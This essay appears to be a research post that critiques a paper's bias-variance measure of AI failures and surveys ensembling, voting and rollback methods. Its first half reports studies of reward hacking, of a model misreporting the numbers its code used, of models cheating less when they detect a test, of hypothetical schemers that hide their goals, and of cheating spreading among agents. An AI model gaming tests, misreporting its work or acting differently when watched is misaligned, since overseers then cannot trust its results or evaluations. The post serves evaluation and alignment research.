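In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues treat reward hacking as part of the bias term and recommend more research on it because other failures seem to be mostly random. But their measure makes this argument harder to support. If a model hacks its reward in 4% of runs on every task, the measure counts 96% of that error as random, so someone relying on the measure alone would group the reward hacking with the industrial accidents.

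Very low and very high cheating rates also limit what the random share can be. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs. If all of that cheating occurred in one scenario, the rate there would be 20%, and the random share would still be 0.80. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, so its random share can't exceed 0.37. On a test with so few scenarios, a model that rarely cheats will always seem to cheat at random.

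Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments that contain the scenarios, which can narrow down which row applies. But it ran each variant only five times. With five runs per task, an uncorrected estimate would put a true random share of 0.96 at about 0.77. The rates are also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Results from another benchmark suggest that cheating can be concentrated in a few environments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but nearly all of the cheating occurred in two environments. The cheats looked at first like errors by the grading program. Closer inspection showed that the model had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did.

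### Models that behave differently when tested

RobertM argues in his critique that the paper largely ignores deceptive schemers, which are models that behave well while people are watching so that they can pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed. He considers a schemer's failures a clear case of bias, because the schemer consistently achieves an outcome that its developers don't want.

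Bias exists only relative to the situations in which researchers measure it, so a high share of random errors in tests does not rule out a harmful goal. Suppose a model sabotages every task unless it sees signs of a test, in which case it makes only unintentional mistakes, in 5% of runs. The random share of its errors is 0.95 in testing and 0 in unobserved work, where it sabotages every task. Even a very thorough set of tests would give 0.95 if the model recognised all of them.

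Some current models change their behaviour when they have evidence that they are being tested. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line to the prompt explaining that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a pass/fail score for a single task, Fable 5.2's random share would rise from 0.66 to 0.93. The added line therefore makes the model look better behaved and its misconduct look more random. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They also don't establish that a model has a hidden plan, since it may have learned that cheating is unwelcome in benchmarks.

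Anthropic's models seem increasingly aware of being tested. In the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses context-dependent misalignment separately from pervasive misalignment, and lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects.

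### Would a capable model with a wrong goal be consistent?

David Johnston, commenting on the critique, gives the best defence of the inference. He starts from a common worry in AI safety, that models' capabilities will generalise to new situations better than their alignment does. Such a model would be good at many things but have the wrong objective. It would usually know the best way to reach that objective and would have no reason to act differently each time unless randomising were a good strategy, so its failures should be consistent.

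Johnston points to an agent in a platform game that learned to move right instead of pursuing a coin. It erred by competently and consistently pursuing the wrong target.

Johnston also considers a model that picks a new objective at random to pursue. He thinks this would be unstable, because a model that lost track of yesterday's objective could choose another one today and undo its own work. If capabilities don't generalise better than alignment, there is less reason to expect a model's mistakes in new situations to be consistent. So if a model's errors are mostly random, that is some evidence that it isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal. Johnston says he doesn't know how strong this evidence is, and thinks a well-calibrated summary would call it extremely weak.

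RobertM replied that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, but doesn't know which will fall faster. He thinks deceptive schemers are possible either way.

We can compare the two positions with a small calculation. Suppose we give each of three possibilities an invented starting probability, and then find that a high share of a model's errors in tests are random.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a high random share | Probability after |
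|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong goal | 60% | 80% | 70.6% |
| A wrong goal that also shows in tests | 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| A wrong goal that the model hides in tests | 20% | 80% | 23.5% |

The total probability of a wrong goal falls from 40% to 29%, as Johnston's argument implies. But the probability of a hidden wrong goal rises slightly, because a model with one is just as likely to produce the test results as a model with no wrong goal. How reassuring the evidence is depends on the probability we gave hidden goals beforehand, and we can't get that probability from the experiments.

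Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments of this kind do. He points out that modern AI developed from the discovery that scaling laws found in toy systems often still hold in much more capable ones.

But a scaling law predicts the same quantity for larger systems that was measured in smaller ones. The quantity measured here is the random share of errors on tasks with sound objectives. Even if the trend continued perfectly, we would need Johnston's argument, or a similar one, to infer from it whether a model has a harmful goal.

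### How one agent's cheating affects others

A model's tendency to misbehave also depends on what other agents have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed them not to bypass the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Breaking these rules to make the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

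This is a small example of a misspecified objective. The cheaters pass the test without doing what the instructions asked, and the honest agents follow the instructions but fail the test, so which group made the error depends on which target we score them against.

Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a record of their teammates' code. Code that had passed the tests was marked as accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it contained an accepted cheat, 94% did. If these rates were the same on every problem, the random share of the failures would be 0.96 with the honest record and 0.06 with the record containing a cheat. The model and the rules were identical, so the text in the record made an occasional lapse nearly systematic.

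Failures that look random across teams can therefore look systematic within one team. Suppose that, by chance, a cheat becomes accepted in one team out of ten. At Vaid's rates, 13% of all agents would cheat, and a researcher who ignored the teams would calculate a random share of 0.87, even though almost every agent in the affected team would cheat. Sohl-Dickstein's hope that separate copies of a model will pursue different goals is least likely to be met when the copies can see one another's work.

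In the first experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code rather than merely copying text, and agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cited its acceptance in their written reasoning as the reason to do the same. When a note explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid considers two explanations: the label may act as permission, and the record may provide a method that works. The 68% rate after the audit note suggests that permission isn't the whole explanation.

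Without shared text, though, the habit mostly disappeared. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. These results fit Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that a goal the model wasn't trained to pursue won't last across instances and time unless something in the context carries it over.

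Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat himself, and all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. The experiments show that context can turn a rare failure into a regular one, but they don't measure how often this happens when companies use teams of agents.

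### What the authors changed

The revised paper now calls the measure "error-incoherence" but still describes errors and models as "more incoherent" in many places, including its abstract. The author who had suggested a more precise name agreed that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, overstated what the results imply for alignment and superintelligence.

Hägele and colleagues made larger changes to the part of the blog post about safety:

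| Subject | Original post | Current post |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | The results "are evidence" that failures may look like accidents | They "are a piece of evidence" |
| Long tasks | Variance dominates on complex tasks | Errors are mostly variance on long tasks, which is the team's most robust finding |
| Research priorities | The results shift alignment priorities | People should worry relatively more about reward hacking |
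| Final point | Incoherent AI is still dangerous | The method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives |

The revision's new final point is a concession that the measurements provide little evidence about hidden objectives, which partly answers RobertM's objection about schemers. However, the revision no longer states explicitly that incoherent AI isn't safe AI, and that statement was one of the clearest safeguards against misreading the results.

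The revision changed the paper's wording more than its central inference. The paper still equates failures dominated by bias with misalignment and those dominated by variance with industrial accidents. It also still concludes that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks probably won't correspond to any stable goal.

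## What reduces random errors, and what remains?

Ensembling, which means running a model several times and combining the results into one answer, reduces random errors because the differences between runs partly cancel. A mistake that every run makes remains in the combined answer.

### Averaging several runs

Suppose a single run has variance V and bias² B, and we average the outcomes of E independent runs. The variances of independent runs add up, so the sum of the outcomes has variance EV. Dividing the sum by E divides its variance by E², which leaves V/E. The bias doesn't change, because an average of several runs has the same expected outcome as one run. The random share of error becomes

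(V/E) / (B + V/E) = V / (V + EB)

In this example, bias² and variance both start at 0.2.

| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.206 | 0.03 |

The error can't fall below 0.2, no matter how many runs we average. The runs also have to be independent. If half of the variance comes from the choice of solved examples in the prompt and all 32 runs use the same examples, the variance falls only to about 0.1.

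Hägele and colleagues tried this with o4-mini on GPQA. The model answered each question 320 times, stating a probability for every option each time. The researchers averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten separate groups of each size. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the Brier bias stayed the same.

Under the KL measure, the bias fell slightly. The team attributes this to the tiny number it adds to every probability. But averaging can change the KL bias even without that number. If half of the runs give an option a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.5, the central answer falls from 0.91 for single runs towards 0.745 as more runs are averaged. The KL bias then rises if that option is right and falls if it is wrong.

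### Voting makes the most common answer more common

Someone who needs a single answer can't use an average of several letters, but can take a majority vote. Voting helps if the model usually gets the question right and hurts if it usually gets it wrong. These are the results for a question with two options:

| Accuracy of one run | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

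Unlike averaging, voting changes the bias. In the second row, five votes raise bias² from 0.36 to 0.47 on a pass/fail score. With more than two options, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% on questions where the model's most common answer is right and 0% on the rest.

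Small changes in average accuracy can therefore hide large changes on individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models that don't use extended reasoning. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. Llama was barely better than guessing before voting, so the Qwen result is more informative.

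Agreement between runs was not a reliable sign that voting would give the right answer. On questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time. Stronger models have a similar problem. Bahuguna cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about nine times in ten. Of their errors, 60% were on questions where they gave largely the same answer to different wordings of the question.

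Voting helps a model more when its answers vary. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of legal and safety questions, voting raised the average scores of 18 out of 20 models. The model whose answers varied most gained the most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers varied little, barely changed.

The random share of error doesn't determine how much voting will help, though. Suppose a model takes two tests of yes/no questions. On the first, its pass rate is 80% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. On the second, its pass rate is 70% on four fifths of the questions and 20% on the rest. The model has an accuracy of 60% and a random share of 0.5 on both tests.

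| Test | One run | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 63% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 68% | 80% |

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how to calculate the best and worst results that voting could give on questions with two options. Two runs per question, on a set with known answers, are enough to estimate the average pass rate and its spread, and to rule out voting when even the best case is a small gain.

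#### Voting on every step

Voting can be much more effective at each step of a task than only at the end. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A separate call to the model handled each move, and the system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because they were more likely to contain other errors.

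If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p, the chance of choosing the right move, is 0.99, a model without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Voting with k = 3 raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 34%, and k = 4 raises it to about 99%. But if p is 0.4, the right move wins the vote only 16% of the time at k = 4, so the method requires that no wrong move be more likely than the right one.

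The puzzle also suits this method unusually well because it divides into tiny steps, each with a known rule. Meyerson and colleagues took that division as given and describe finding a good division automatically as an open problem.

### Choosing with a check

A reliable check, such as a set of unit tests for software, can identify a right answer even when right answers are rare. If a model solves a problem in 5% of runs, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 64% with 20 runs and 95% with 60. A majority vote would almost never pick the right program if the wrong ones mostly agreed.

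When a model passes 5% of the time, 95% of its error is systematic under the pass/fail measure. Rerunning the task and using a reliable check to pick out a success can still remove most of that error. Reruns can therefore help even when the bias is large, but only if the model sometimes succeeds and there is a way to tell when it has.

Mistakes in the check limit what more runs can achieve. Suppose 5% of the programs a model writes are correct, and the check accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. Then only 34% of the accepted programs are correct, no matter how many the model writes. If the check accepts 1% of the wrong programs instead, the figure is 84%.

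*SWE-World* (2026) used other models to check eight attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified and choose one. The quality of the check made a large difference. The best model, which predicted a detailed test report for each attempt, raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two others reached only 59.4% and 59.6%.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent tried each of the 500 problems eight times, with different starting instructions each time, and solved 305 at least once. A search that ran tests to reproduce each bug solved 52.8%, compared with 46.8% for an ordinary set of eight attempts, and used less than half as many steps. The search didn't count tests that passed both before and after the repair, since they hadn't reproduced the bug. When the agent instead had to review its own work repeatedly, 78% to 85% of the reviews left the code unchanged.

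### When actions can't be undone

Hägele and colleagues consider ensembling impractical for actions in the real world because they usually can't be undone. For example, an agent can't send five versions of an email and then vote on which one the recipient gets.

Much of an agent's work can still be repeated before it affects the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which the software can always roll back, and the outside world, where only some actions can be undone. An agent can draft several plans, or write several patches in separate copies of a program, before it commits to one. It can also repeat the last check before an irreversible step. For example, an agent deleting the records of inactive customers could first list them in two separate runs and delete nothing unless the lists match. If each run has an independent 5% chance of including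 a given wrong record, both will include it only 0.25% of the time. But if the agent always misunderstands which customers count as inactive, the lists will match and both will be wrong.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in a task. It saves the agent's context and files at every step. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier step, and the system restores the context and files from that step and adds notes on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system restored the context but not the files, the rate was 43.9%, worse than carrying on without going back.

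In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, including six deliberately damaged ones it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting overwrote the damaged files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. One that restarted from scratch 26 times got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and never completed everything in one attempt. The agent that went back to just before the mistake kept its repairs and finished the task.

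After every submission, the benchmark identified the first unmet requirement, which is help that many real tasks don't provide. The system also restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or changes to other services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, as even rarer than other kinds of rollback.

Actions with outside effects are hard to undo, so it makes sense to check them in advance. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that holding such actions in a buffer until they pass a check reduces irreversible mistakes. But checking every action can backfire. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a safety monitor that reviewed each action and blocked those it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 solved markedly fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, and only 49% of tasks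 had the same result in all three runs, so the monitor apparently added randomness.

### What temperature zero does

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens, but the resulting answer can still be wrong, and it may not even be the answer the model gives most often with ordinary sampling. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in three ways. It starts the first way 40% of the time and then always gets the answer wrong. It starts each of the other two ways 30% of the time and then always gets the answer right. With ordinary sampling, the model is right 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always starts the first way and is always wrong.

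Lowering the temperature to 0 affects some models' accuracy more than others'. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both temperature 0 and its usual setting of 0.2.

Results can also vary between identical runs at temperature 0. In Zhuang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini at that setting, a quarter of the results differed across three such runs. Some of that variation may have come from the tools, and some from rounding, which depends on the server's batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that storing numbers in a more precise 16-bit format cut the variation that rounding causes in the top token's probability by more than three quarters.

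Software that gives the same result for any batch size can remove this source of variation, and developers of model-serving software have begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). With such software and a fixed random seed, the model's own output can be repeatable at any temperature. This helps in reproducing bugs, but many users can't control these settings. Rabanser and colleagues note that the reasoning models they tested don't let users set the temperature.

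### Matching the repair to the error

The results of repeated runs on each task are a better guide to repairs than one figure for a whole test.

| What repeated runs show | What to try |
|---|---|
| The right answer is the most common one | Take a vote, or check the result and rerun failures |
| The right answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | Use a reliable check to choose among runs, and avoid voting |
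| The same wrong answer appears every time | Check the answer key, then change the instructions, the information provided or the training |
| Every run is wrong in a different way | Split the task into smaller steps, or use a more capable model |

Systematic failures are often easier to work on because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, developers can debug a fixed set of tasks.

Clearer instructions can also reduce random errors. In Yagubyan's tests of office agents, the details that agents passed to their tools had an average similarity of 0.52 across runs when the request was ambiguous, compared with 0.72 when it was clear. The choice of model had no statistically significant effect on this similarity. If a request has several reasonable meanings, voting across runs will select the one the model chooses most often, which may not be what the user meant, whereas clarifying the request removes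 the ambiguity.

If the objective is wrong, more runs can make the outcome worse, so developers need to correct it first. Suppose a developer runs an agent 20 times on a problem like Vaid's, where only a cheating program can pass the faulty test, and keeps any program that passes. At the 7% cheating rate of Vaid's lone agents, there is a 77% chance that at least one run will cheat and the developer will keep a cheating program.
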